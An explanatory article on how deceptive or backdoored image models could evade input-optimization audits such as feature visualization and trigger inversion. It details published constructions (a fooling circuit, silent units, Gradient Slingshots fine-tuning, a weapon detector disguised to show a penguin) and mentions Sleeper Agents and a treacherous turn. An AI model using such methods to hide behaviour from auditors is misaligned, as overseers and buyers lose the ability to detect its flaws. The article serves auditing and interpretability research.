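# Could a deceptive model evade interpretability audits based on input optimization?

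## How an audit by input optimization works, and what evading it would mean

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, and a person can learn very little about what the network will do by reading them. Buyers, regulators and developers therefore use audits. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines audits as structured evaluations that identify risks by assessing how well models and methods meet stated requirements. The simplest audit runs the network on test cases and checks the outputs. But the possible inputs vastly outnumber any set of test cases, and a fault may appear only on an input that no tester thought to try.

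In an input-optimization audit, the auditor picks a response, either inside the network or at its output, and has a computer search for an input that produces it. The auditor then draws conclusions about the model from what the search returns. A model could therefore be deceptive, meaning that it looks harmless under audit but keeps a harmful behaviour. Calling a model deceptive in this sense doesn't imply that it has intentions, since a developer may have built the deception in.

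### How the search climbs

The search measures how strongly a unit responds to an input, which is called the unit's activation. A unit is any part of a network whose activation an auditor can read. It may be a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image) or a direction (a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer). In an image classifier, for example, one unit near the output might respond strongly to photographs of feathers and weakly to most other things.

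The idea of finding out what a unit does by looking for its favourite input comes from neuroscience. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, trace it to the experiments of the 1950s in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. With an artificial network the experimenter can calculate the preferred input instead of hoping to come across it. The task, activation maximization, has a one-line statement:

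x* = argmax f(x)

Here x is an input, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives x, and x* is the input that maximizes this activation.

No one can try every image, so the computer climbs. It starts from random noise. It then works out, for each pixel, whether making that pixel slightly brighter would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. For a colour image 227 pixels square it has 154,587 entries, three per pixel. The computer nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient for the altered image and repeats:

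xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The subscript t counts the steps and ε sets their size. The audit uses much the same arithmetic as training a network, but changes the input instead of the weights. Each step relies only on the slope at the current image, so the search can finish on a low peak and miss a higher one elsewhere, and nothing in the procedure reveals that this has happened.

Left to itself, the climb usually produces rubbish. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that a standard classifier labels "bell pepper" and that strongly excites the bell pepper unit, yet a person sees only fine-grained coloured noise. The space of possible images is enormous, almost none of them look like photographs, and many of the ones that do not can still drive a unit hard. To get a picture that a person can interpret, the auditor subtracts a penalty R(x) for unnatural images:

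x* = argmax (f(x) − R(x))

R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so that smooth images receive a smaller penalty than speckled ones. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes two other families of constraint. One shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. The other limits the search to images that a separate model, trained on real photographs, can generate. The paper's recipe ran for 2,560 steps, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees.

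Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert point out that if these constraints include a strong learned model of photographs, it may be unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which from the constraint. Constraints also make some inputs harder for the search to find. If only a speckled pattern triggers a harmful behaviour, a search that penalizes speckle is poorly suited to finding that pattern.

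### Two questions for one search

Feature visualization uses the search to find what a unit responds to. Suppose a company sells software that screens photographs of job applicants, and an auditor wants to know whether any unit in it responds to skin colour. The auditor synthesizes a preferred image for each unit and looks through the results. The auditor can then study circuits, which are sets of connected units that together carry out one function. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in an image classifier that combines earlier units that respond to wheels in the lower part of its field of view with others that respond to windows in the upper part.

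A single optimized image per unit can mislead even without tampering. In the same classifier, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One run of the search might return only the cat. They therefore pair each optimized image with the real images from the data that excite the unit most. Because the search adds everything in the optimized image to make the unit fire, that image shows what can cause firing. The real images show what the unit responds to in practice and can reveal other kinds of stimulus that the search missed.

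Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a hidden behaviour, usually a backdoor (or trojan), which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of American street signs to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point, so a routine test would have missed the backdoor. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works, which in this case is the share of stickered stop signs labelled as speed limit signs.

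An auditor who suspects such a backdoor does not know what the sticker looks like. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct it by optimizing a change to the input until the suspect output appears. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes an early detector based on how large that change must be.

Researchers test a detector of this kind on many models that they already know to be bad or clean. The largest such test was TrojAI, a programme of the American intelligence research agency IARPA, for which evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), relies mainly on a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two backdoored models score 0.9 and 0.4,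 and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.1, the backdoored model scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks models, so an auditor with a single model to judge still has to decide what score to treat as suspicious.

When feature visualization turns up nothing alarming, an auditor may infer that a unit whose picture shows feathers detects feathers, and that a network with only harmless pictures has no unit devoted to anything worse. When trigger inversion finds no trigger, the auditor may infer that there is probably no backdoor, since a backdoor would have left a trigger to find. Both inferences assume that the search would have found the incriminating input if one existed. Feature visualization also assumes that a unit responds to synthetic images much as it does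 to real ones. A harmful find requires less support, but it can also mislead. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, because an ordinary classification error can look very much like a backdoor.

### The two conditions for evasion

A model evades an input-optimization audit when the search returns harmless inputs but the model still behaves harmfully on the inputs that matter, such as those containing a backdoor's trigger or, for a unit that responds to skin colour, the photographs applicants send in.

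Evasion requires both conditions. If a developer removes a backdoor, the search will correctly return harmless inputs. Even when a backdoor works perfectly, the audit has succeeded if trigger inversion recovers the sticker. An experiment that claims to show evasion therefore has to measure both the search result and the behaviour on the same model.

Gu and colleagues similarly required their attacker's backdoored model to reach the customer's required accuracy on ordinary test data and to misbehave on triggered inputs. Evading a search is harder, because the auditor isn't limited to data collected in advance and can search for the trigger. A closer match is the definition in *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), which calls a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. The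 paper also presents networks built to display false pictures in this way.

In practice the second condition is a matter of degree, because an evader can give up some of the behaviour to gain some concealment. TrojAI normally tested detectors on backdoors that worked nearly every time; in one round for language models, the attack success rate had to exceed 95 per cent. Reese and colleagues also tried the best detectors from that round on 12 models with less dependable backdoors. Four detectors had scored a perfect 1.0 on the original models, and in the worst case performance dropped to roughly chance. In an earlier round, on models that answer questions about a text, the same kind of change lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. Twelve models is a small sample, and not all the detectors were based on input search. Still, a backdoor that works one time in three may be enough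 for an attacker who can try repeatedly, so a report of successful evasion means little without the attack success rate.

### Where evasion could come from

Evasion would most obviously come from a developer, or someone else with access to the model, who alters it on purpose. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a start-up that wants to hide some of its model's behaviour from a regulator whose audit uses feature visualization. They doubt this is common today and offer their manipulated networks as a proof of concept.

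Training could also produce evasion that nobody planned. Suppose a company audits every version of its model and retrains whenever the search returns something alarming. The retraining may remove the harmful behaviour, or it may leave the behaviour in place and change only what the search finds. The model would pass the audit either way. *Sleeper Agents*, a study of language models with planted backdoors, provides a partial precedent. As Reese and colleagues summarize it, training those models against inputs that provoked bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognize their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour instead of eliminating it. That training did not reward passing an input-optimization audit, so the study shows that similar pressure can conceal a behaviour, but leaves open whether it would conceal one from a gradient search.

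The remaining possibility is that a model knows about audits and acts on that knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "treacherous turn" for a system that behaves well while people can still stop it and stops behaving well once they cannot. The TrojAI evaluators tried to make such a turn emerge on its own by training small agents in simple simulated environments whose rewards favoured it. None emerged, although the evaluators could easily plant similar behaviour by manipulating the training. Because the agents were so simple, this result provides little evidence about what a large language model might do.

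In all of these routes, whatever defeats the search must already be in the weights when the audit starts, because the weights do not change while the search runs. Two models with identical weights will respond identically to the same search, whether an engineer arranged those weights or they arose during training. The source does affect how likely such weights are to exist and how much knowledge of the audit went into making them.

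### What each side has to work with

Computing gradients requires access to the inside of the model. Casper and colleagues define black-box access as being able only to submit inputs and read outputs, and white-box access as also having the weights, activations and gradients. They also describe an intermediate arrangement in which the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. This intermediate access is enough for the searches described above.

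*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of access in AI auditing, points out that white-box access rarely includes the training data. Without that data, an auditor cannot look for the doctored examples that planted a backdoor, and has to find natural inputs elsewhere to compare with the optimized ones. Wang and colleagues' method requires only the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean samples and enough computing power.

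A clean reference model helps the auditor a great deal. Many developers start from a public model and adjust it, and if the auditor has the original, comparing the two sets of weights shows exactly what the developer changed. Reese and colleagues found that this made detection significantly easier, especially for weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights instead of searching for inputs. TrojAI also gave its contestants labelled examples of clean and backdoored models to learn from. The first round supplied 1,000 examples, while some later rounds supplied one of each kind, which is closer to what an auditor could expect outside a competition.

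What the evader knows and controls varies just as much between experiments. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' study could doctor the training data, change the training settings or write the weights by hand, but the customer chose the network's architecture and kept the test data private. Geirhos and colleagues let their evader change the model in any way, including adding parts. The evader knew which visualization method the auditor would use but couldn't control its settings or its random starting image. The freedom to add parts matters because a buyer can compare a network's layout with the published design, and Reese and colleagues consider architectural changes easier to discover than changes hidden in the weights.

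Knowing the test makes it easier to evade. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know an auditor's test cases can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The equivalent for backdoors is an adaptive attack, in which the designer builds the backdoor with knowledge of the detector it must evade. A detector that catches every backdoor in a collection built before the detector was known has not yet been tested against adaptive attacks.

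## Added components that make a unit display a false image

An evader who can add components to a network can pass feature visualization without changing the harmful behaviour. The added components steer the search towards a harmless image and do nothing when the network processes photographs. Geirhos and colleagues built two versions, each in a different image classifier. Both exploit differences between the images that a search produces and the images that a network receives in use.

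### A circuit that switches between two paths

Geirhos and colleagues inserted a "fooling circuit" into Inception-V1, an image classifier. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and its last layer has one unit for each class. Suppose unit F responds to feathers, so feature visualization of F produces a picture of feathers. The evader wants a new unit, A, that responds to photographs just as F does but displays a doughnut when an auditor visualizes it. The network already contains a unit, D, that responds to doughnuts.

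The circuit has six units. D, F and a classifier unit E feed two intermediate units, B and C, which feed A. E is the output of a small separate network that takes in the whole image and returns 1 for a natural image and 0 for an optimized one. The rest is arithmetic:

B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. The constant k, here 100, must be at least as large as any activation that D or F can reach.

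When the network processes a photograph of feathers, E is 1, F might be 8, and D might be 1. B is then ReLU(1 − 100), which is 0, and C is ReLU(8 − 0), which is 8. A is therefore 8, all of it from F. Partway through a visualization, E is 0, F might be 3, and D might be 12. B is then 12, and C is ReLU(3 − 100), which is 0, so A is 12, all of it from D.

The circuit also redirects the gradient. ReLU is flat below zero, so a pixel change that slightly raises F does not affect C or A. Every step of the search therefore increases D, and an auditor looking for A's preferred image gets D's instead.

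For this to work, E has to classify the images from every step of the search correctly, not only the last. Geirhos and colleagues ran 35 searches for each of the 1,000 class units and saved 15 images from each run, many of them little more than coloured noise. They trained E on 472,500 of these images and about 1.28 million photographs. It correctly classified 99.49 per cent of the images held back from training. The task is easy because no image in a search, from the initial noise to the final synthetic picture, resembles a photograph.

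When E misclassifies a photograph as an optimized image, A takes its value from the wrong unit, which in the example means 1 instead of 8. These errors lower the network's accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues added a copy of the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each one displayed the picture belonging to the unit 100 places away, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, a loss of about 200 correct answers on the 50,000 test photographs. A buyer checking the advertised accuracy would be unlikely to notice. On photographs of things outside the 1,000 classes, the altered network gave the same answer as the original for 5,797 of 5,878 images, so the circuit makes this error somewhat more often on unfamiliar images.

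Geirhos and colleagues also produced a false image without using an existing unit. They replaced D with a single filter whose weights were the pixel values of the *Mona Lisa*. A filter multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so its gradient equals its weights, and each step of gradient ascent adds a little more of the portrait to the image.

Changing the settings of the search may not help an auditor avoid detection by E. When Geirhos and colleagues switched off the random shifts, rotations and rescalings, the pictures changed substantially, but E detected them just as reliably. They also prove that, for any search procedure that never passes through a natural image, some neural network behaves exactly like F on natural images and exactly like D during the search.

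### Units that stay silent on photographs

Optimized images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. For example, *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts brain activity, an optimized image activated the model's version of a face-selective brain region about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face. Geirhos and colleagues used this difference in activation to disguise a unit without needing a classifier.

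They took a layer of ResNet-50, another standard image classifier, and added a second filter alongside each existing one. In simplified form, the new output is:

new activation = y + ReLU(s − T)

Here y is the original activation, s is the response of the added filter, and T is a threshold based on the strongest response recorded on natural images. If T is 20, no photograph in the recorded set pushes s above 20, so the second term is zero for all of them and the layer behaves as before. If a search raises s to 60, the second term adds 40.

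The added filter blends the original filter with a strong unrelated pattern, so a search that increases the original unit's activation also raises s. Once s passes the threshold, the unrelated pattern dominates the gradient and determines the resulting image.

All 512 units in the layer came to display nearly the same image, and the network's accuracy did not change. Its predictions matched the original network's on all 15,878 photographs from two other collections. The method also worked in an earlier layer, in two layers at once, and when the search started from a photograph instead of noise.

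The method worked less well on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network trained to be less sensitive to tiny, deliberately chosen changes in its input. The gap in activation between optimized and natural images was narrower in this network, and for some units a photograph produced the higher activation. Geirhos and colleagues had to lower the threshold so that the strongest one per cent of natural responses could exceed it, and accuracy fell from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent.

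They also point out that an auditor could get around silent units by searching for an image that raises the activation to a moderate level and then stopping, which would leave the added filters inactive. They predict that evaders and auditors would keep adapting to each other, as in research on adversarial attacks, since an evader who expected this search could design a different disguise.

### How an auditor could find the added parts

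An auditor who can run feature visualization can usually also list the network's parts. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) argue that checking this list easily exposes both disguises, especially in networks with public layouts, such as Inception-V1 and ResNet-50. The fooling circuit needs an extra network running from the input image to the last layer. The *Mona Lisa* version also needs a filter as wide as the entire image, 224 pixels. Silent units need an additional set of filters in a block where the published design has none. Bareeva and colleagues' own method only adjusts existing weights, so it adds no parts for an auditor to find.

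If a company has designed its own architecture, the auditor has no published layout to compare it with and must work out what each part is for. Even then, the fooling circuit changes the picture for A but not for D or F, so an auditor looking for a unit that responds to skin colour would still find it by visualizing F. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that one unit with a false picture is already a problem for anyone who relies on such pictures. For silent units, an auditor should be able to recover the original picture by measuring the activation just before the network adds the extra term.

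An auditor can also compare the image a unit displays with the photographs that excite it most. If A displays a doughnut but those photographs all show feathers, something is wrong. Olah and colleagues recommended using both for other reasons, and Geirhos and colleagues endorse the practice but don't consider it secure. An evader could lower the threshold of the silent units until the top five per cent of photographs exceeded it, and those photographs would then mislead the auditor too. The network would also respond differently to them, so the evader would lose some of the original behaviour.

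The two constructions therefore prove that a network can meet both conditions for evasion when the auditor looks only at visualizations. They are less of a threat to an auditor who also inspects the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues say that a detector is easy to build once someone knows which trick to look for, but that the number of possible tricks is vast.

### Separate paths in unaltered networks

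The fooling circuit sends photographs and optimized images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues then checked whether something similar happens in an unaltered network. Photographs of cats excite a cat unit in the last layer through earlier units that respond to features such as fur and paws. If an optimized cat picture explains how the network recognizes cats, it should excite many of the same earlier units.

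They tested this in the original Inception-V1, which has 138 layers and sub-layers. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the units' responses to two images, which is high when the units that respond most to one image also respond most to the other. They then rescaled the result so that a visualization scores 1 if it is as similar to a photograph of its class as two photographs of that class are to each other, and 0 if it is only as similar as two photographs from different classes. For example, if two cat photographs correlate at 0.5 in some layer, a cat and an aeroplane at 0.3, and a cat photograph and a cat visualization at 0.35, the visualization scores 0.25, because 0.35 is a quarter of the way from 0.3 to 0.5.

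The scores stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a photographed cat were about as similar to those for a photographed pizza as to those for an optimized cat. The scores rose in the last third. Some rise is expected because the search is designed to excite a unit in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues also caution that similar activations near the end do not show that the network processed the images in the same way.

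The mismatch between synthetic pictures and photographs continued past the earliest layers, which respond to edges and simple textures, into layers whose units Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. One might expect a mismatch in the earliest layers, but a picture that explains how the network recognizes cats ought to match a photograph of a cat in the later ones.

A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might fail in the same way. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with two other sets of photographs. One contained newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes, on which classifiers typically lose 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy, and the other contained only objects outside those classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same unfamiliar object still produced much more similar activations than a visualization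 and a photograph did. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, although optimized images may be much stranger than the photographs in either set.

Geirhos and colleagues sampled only ten classes, with ten visualizations each, because a full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing. They examined only last-layer units in one network, using one visualization method. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

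*Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a related pattern in another kind of optimized image, a white canvas with a few optimized marks that models represent internally as similar to a photograph of some target object. When the canvas was blended with the photograph, the similarity often dropped sharply partway through and recovered only when the photograph dominated. If the canvas were a faint version of the photograph, the similarity should have stayed high throughout.

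The last unit does respond strongly to an optimized cat picture, but the results undermine the further inference that the network handles pictures of real cats in the same way. They also make a gate like E seem less unusual, because an ordinary network's activations already differ between optimized and real images. They don't show whether training could produce such a gate without a designer.

A picture can also pass the check and still be misleading. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. A unit that responds only to grass might have a visualization showing a realistic cow in a field. That picture would pass the check, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows.

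### What a maximum reveals about the rest of a function

Even a perfect search would find only the input that activates a unit most and, if run in reverse, the input that activates it least. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well someone who knows these two inputs and their activations could predict the unit's activation for any other input.

A unit with a single input x between 0 and 1 might have its lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and its highest, 1, at x = 1. Its activation could stay at 0 until x reaches 0.5 and then climb steadily to 1, or it could climb steadily from the start, reach 1 at x = 0.5 and stay there. Both fit the two known points, but at x = 0.5 the activation is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. The safest guess is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range in either case.

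The theorems extend this to neural networks in general. For any unit and any method of predicting its activations from its two extremes, another possible unit has the same extremes but makes the method wrong by at least half the range on some input. Knowing the extremes therefore doesn't guarantee being able to tell whether the activation for a given input is nearer the top or the bottom. Two units could produce the same picture of feathers even though one of them also responds, slightly less strongly, to skin colour.

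If an auditor cares only about activations above a certain level, and a unit's true maximum is below it, no input is a concern. But a gradient search may stop at a lower peak, so in practice the auditor does not know the true maximum.

Extra knowledge about the function can help, though most of the assumptions that Geirhos and colleagues examined are not enough:

| What the auditor knows about the function | What the two extremes guarantee |
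|---|---|
| It is a neural network, trained or not | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | Nothing better than guessing the midpoint |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | The error can still reach a quarter of the range |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Useful predictions only if the limit is low |
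| It is a straight line with one input | Exact prediction everywhere |
| It is constant | Exact prediction everywhere |

The example above shows why steepness matters. Both versions of the unit climb at a slope of 2. If the auditor knew that the slope never exceeded 1, they would know that the unit rises from 0 to 1 in a straight line, and so would know every value in between.

With two or more inputs, the images that give the lowest and highest activations no longer determine what a unit measures, even if the unit is linear. Suppose a unit looks at two pixels, and its activation is lowest when the left pixel is dark and the right one bright, and highest when the left is bright and the right dark. The unit might be measuring the brightness of the left pixel or the darkness of the right one. When both pixels are bright, its activation would be highest if it measures the left pixel and lowest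 if it measures the right. A real image classifier has about 150,000 inputs and is far from linear.

These are worst-case results, and people do somewhat better in practice. Geirhos and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which volunteers studied visualizations of a unit, then picked which of two photographs activated it more. The volunteers beat chance, but the choice was easier because the photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. This is consistent with the theorems, because people's guesses may happen to suit the units that training usually produces. Geirhos and colleagues say it is an open problem how often training produces units that don't suit those guesses, and they note that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn.

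That reassurance is weaker when someone may be trying to deceive the auditor, because that person can choose weights for which the usual guess fails. The fooling circuit is a hand-built example.

Geirhos and colleagues see two ways forward: abandon the search for maxima, or build networks whose structure is known to be simpler. They offer slight evidence for the second. Across 84 units of Inception-V1, people tended to find a unit easier to interpret when the first steps of the search ran in a straighter line, with a correlation of magnitude 0.36. A broader measure of straightness was not significantly related to ease of interpretation.

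### Searches that stay closer to photographs

Geirhos and colleagues still call visualizations a useful tool for analysing what happens inside a network. Their conference poster recommends them for exploring and generating hypotheses, but not for confirming anything. By that standard, an auditor of hiring software can treat a unit that displays faces as a lead to follow, but learns little from finding only feathers.

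Better constraints on the image could help. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) introduced a method called MACO. Any image can be written as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine speckle. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average for real photographs, so the search can change only the phases. This prevents the search from filling the image with fine speckle, while leaving it free to adjust phase, which people mainly rely on to recognize objects.

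Fel and colleagues tested the pictures by asking 174 people which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would excite a unit more. Those who had studied MACO pictures did better than those who had studied pictures made with the older method of Olah and colleagues. The older method's pictures gave no significant advantage over having no pictures.

This evidence concerns the legibility of images from honest networks, so it doesn't show that the method resists evasion. MACO would remove one obvious difference between optimized images and photographs, so an evader might have to retrain E. But a classifier could probably still learn to distinguish MACO images from photographs. The constraint may also hide some of a network's faults, since Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing them may require images that depart from the statistics of natural images.

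*Feature Accentuation* (2024) responds to the finding about separate paths. Its search starts from a photograph and penalizes images whose activations in a chosen earlier layer differ from the photograph's. When the paper repeated the path check, ordinary visualizations failed again, but the new images passed. On average, they were closer to photographs of their class than those photographs were to one another. This result is partly due to the penalty, which favors natural activations. Without it, the images drifted back towards the paths of ordinary visualizations.

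The new images helped human readers only modestly. Given a choice between two images, people picked the one that excited the unit 50.3 per cent of the time with no explanation, 55.9 per cent with example photographs and 58.4 per cent with the new images. For an audit, the penalty that keeps activations near natural levels matters more than starting from photographs. It might prevent the added filters from switching on, while silent units misled ordinary searches that began from photographs.

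*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) took one of the two courses that Geirhos and colleagues had proposed, which was to abandon maximization. The method records how strongly units in several layers respond to a set of reference photographs, such as pictures of one class or the image patches that excite a unit most. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution. A picture that repeats the same eye fifty times scores badly because it produces too many high activations.

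ResNet-50 assigned 99.90 per cent of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.43 per cent of MACO's and 21.30 per cent of the older method's. The two low figures are surprising, since both methods try to excite the unit for that class. MACO did much better in Fel and colleagues' tests, where other classifiers recognized between 48 and 97 per cent of its pictures, but those tests used different networks and larger images. Participants in a 58-person study also found VITAL's pictures easier to understand.

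Work on the problem continues. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes another method based on the distribution of natural images.

Because VITAL optimizes for ordinary levels of activation, it should not activate silent units. But it depends on the auditor's reference photographs. If a unit responds to a particular sticker and none of those photographs contains it, nothing in the method steers the generated image toward the sticker. A search for the input that maximizes activation is easier to fool, but it can find inputs that nobody thought to collect.

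## Fine-tuning that leads the search to a chosen image

The fooling circuit and the silent units both add parts to the network that an auditor could find. An evader can avoid this by fine-tuning, which trains a finished network a little further and changes its weights but not its layout. After fine-tuning with Gradient Slingshots, a method from Bareeva and colleagues, a search for one chosen unit's preferred input ends at an image the evader picked, while the unit still responds to photographs much as before.

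Like the fooling circuit, this method exploits the gap between photographs and the images a search passes through, which never come close to them. The evader changes a unit's activations on the images the search will pass through and leaves its activations on photographs alone.

A toy network shows this in two dimensions. It separates points inside a circle of radius 2 from points in a ring between 4 and 5 units from the centre. Bareeva and colleagues assumed that a search would start near (15, −20) and chose (20, −10) as its destination, both far outside the ring. After fine-tuning, a smooth slope led from the first point to the second, while the activations on the training points stayed largely the same.

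### A slope that points at the target

Let q be the current image in the search and z the target image. (In most of the experiments, q is strictly a list of wave strengths from which the search builds the image, but the argument is the same.) In the region that the search crosses, the evader wants the unit's activation to be

φ(q) = C − (γ/2) ‖z − q‖²

Here ‖z − q‖ is the distance between the current image and the target, γ sets the steepness and C is a constant. The activation is highest at the target and falls with the square of the distance from it. The gradient of this function is

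∇φ(q) = γ(z − q)

which points straight at the target from everywhere in the region. A search with step size ε therefore moves from qᵢ to

qᵢ₊₁ = qᵢ + εγ(z − qᵢ)

and the distance that remains shrinks by the same factor at every step:

‖z − qᵢ₊₁‖ = (1 − εγ) ‖z − qᵢ‖

If εγ is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance. After 50 steps, 0.9⁵⁰ of the original distance is left, or about 0.5 per cent.

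The reshaped region has to contain the search's whole path to the target image. Bareeva and colleagues build it from a "slingshot zone" around the expected starting point, a "landing zone" around the target and a "tunnel" made of all the straight lines between the two zones. Each step moves the image part of the way along a straight line to the target, so a search that starts in the slingshot zone never leaves the tunnel. Outside the reshaped region, the unit keeps its original activation.

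The proof assumes that the step size is below 1/γ, that the search omits the random shifts and rotations that make pictures readable, and that the evader knows roughly where the search will start. The starting point is easy to guess because the standard software starts from random noise that averages zero.

A real network can only approximate this function. The fine-tuning minimizes a weighted sum of two errors:

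L = αL_P + (1 − α)L_M

The manipulation loss, L_M, measures how much the unit's gradient at sample points in the tunnel differs from γ(z − q). The preservation loss, L_P, measures how much the activations of the chosen unit and the rest of its layer have changed on real images. The evader chooses the weight of the preservation loss, α, between 0 and 1.

### The price in accuracy

Bareeva and colleagues tried the method on ResNet-50, with the random shifts and rotations turned on. They chose the unit for the class "wolf spider" and a target photograph of a Dalmatian with a tennis ball. Each row after the first is for a copy of the network fine-tuned with a different α.

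| Weight on preservation (α) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | AUROC for wolf spiders | Similarity of the picture to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.13 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 76.07 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.70 | 75.77 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 0.64 | 75.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 71.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 52.09 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.54 |

AUROC here is the chance that a random photograph of a wolf spider activates the unit more than a random photograph of something else. The last column is a CLIP score averaged over 100 searches. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and even unrelated images score well above zero.

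At an α of 0.64, the evader loses one percentage point of accuracy, or about 500 of the 50,000 test photographs, and the unit still detects wolf spiders as reliably as before. Lowering α further puts more weight on producing the false picture, but this soon becomes counterproductive. At 0.05, the network classifies almost every photograph wrongly, and the picture is hardly closer to the target than the original was. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that such drastic retraining creates new peaks far from the target. They also think the network may need its existing features to memorize the target.

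Even at the best settings, the picture reproduced only parts of the photograph. It had a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of the tennis ball, but not the composition. Small networks that classify small images reproduced their targets almost perfectly. ViT-L/32, a vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into patches and relates them to one another), produced a rocky scene with shapes like sea lions in place of broccoli. By the CLIP measure, that picture was no closer to the target photograph than the original picture had been, but it matched the description "sea lions" better.

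An evader may not need a good likeness of the chosen image, since hiding a spider only requires a picture without one. On ResNet-50, the picture's match to the words "wolf spider" fell from 0.29 to 0.23 after fine-tuning, the same as the original spider picture's match to the word "Dalmatian".

The choice of unit made little difference when Bareeva and colleagues repeated the attack on the first ten class units of ResNet-50, one at a time. Each picture moved clearly towards the Dalmatian. The target image mattered more. In a smaller network, natural photographs worked better as targets than a sketch or a plain pink square, and the best target for a unit that detects gondolas was a bird on water with a gondola-like outline.

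Larger networks lost less accuracy when manipulated. Bareeva and colleagues fine-tuned 16 VGG classifiers, with four depths and four widths, so that input optimization on each one's cat unit produced a goldfish. Among the shallowest networks, accuracy fell by 50.84 percentage points in the narrowest and 4.93 in the widest. Among the deepest, it fell by 30.47 and 2.29 points, respectively. The wide networks also produced closer copies of the goldfish. A likely reason for both results is that a network with more weights has more room to store an extra image without disturbing its other functions.

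This is bad news for audits of large models, but the VGG networks classified images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Bareeva and colleagues think that likeness depends on the number and size of a network's filters relative to the size of its input. If so, a bigger network with bigger images gains less likeness than the VGG results alone suggest.

### A weapon detector that displays a penguin

The wolf spider unit was harmless, so Bareeva and colleagues also tested a model with a flaw worth hiding. They built a weapon detector on top of CLIP and trained it with false labels so that it classified every assault rifle as "not a weapon". They estimated the direction inside CLIP that represents assault rifles by subtracting the average activations on 500 assorted photographs from the average on 27 photographs of rifles. After fine-tuning, optimizing an input to activate this direction produced an image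 of a gentoo penguin.

The altered detector still missed every assault rifle, and the direction still separated rifles from other images with an AUROC of 1.00. Accuracy on other weapons fell from 99.30 to 98.04 per cent. The picture's similarity to the target photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The model therefore met both conditions for evasion at once.

Suppose an auditor splits the detector's activations into features, visualizes each one and then traces which features push an image towards "not a weapon". In the original detector, the visualization of one of those features shows a rifle, which reveals the flaw. In the altered detector, it shows a penguin, which is good evidence that an image contains no weapon, so the auditor doesn't investigate the feature further.

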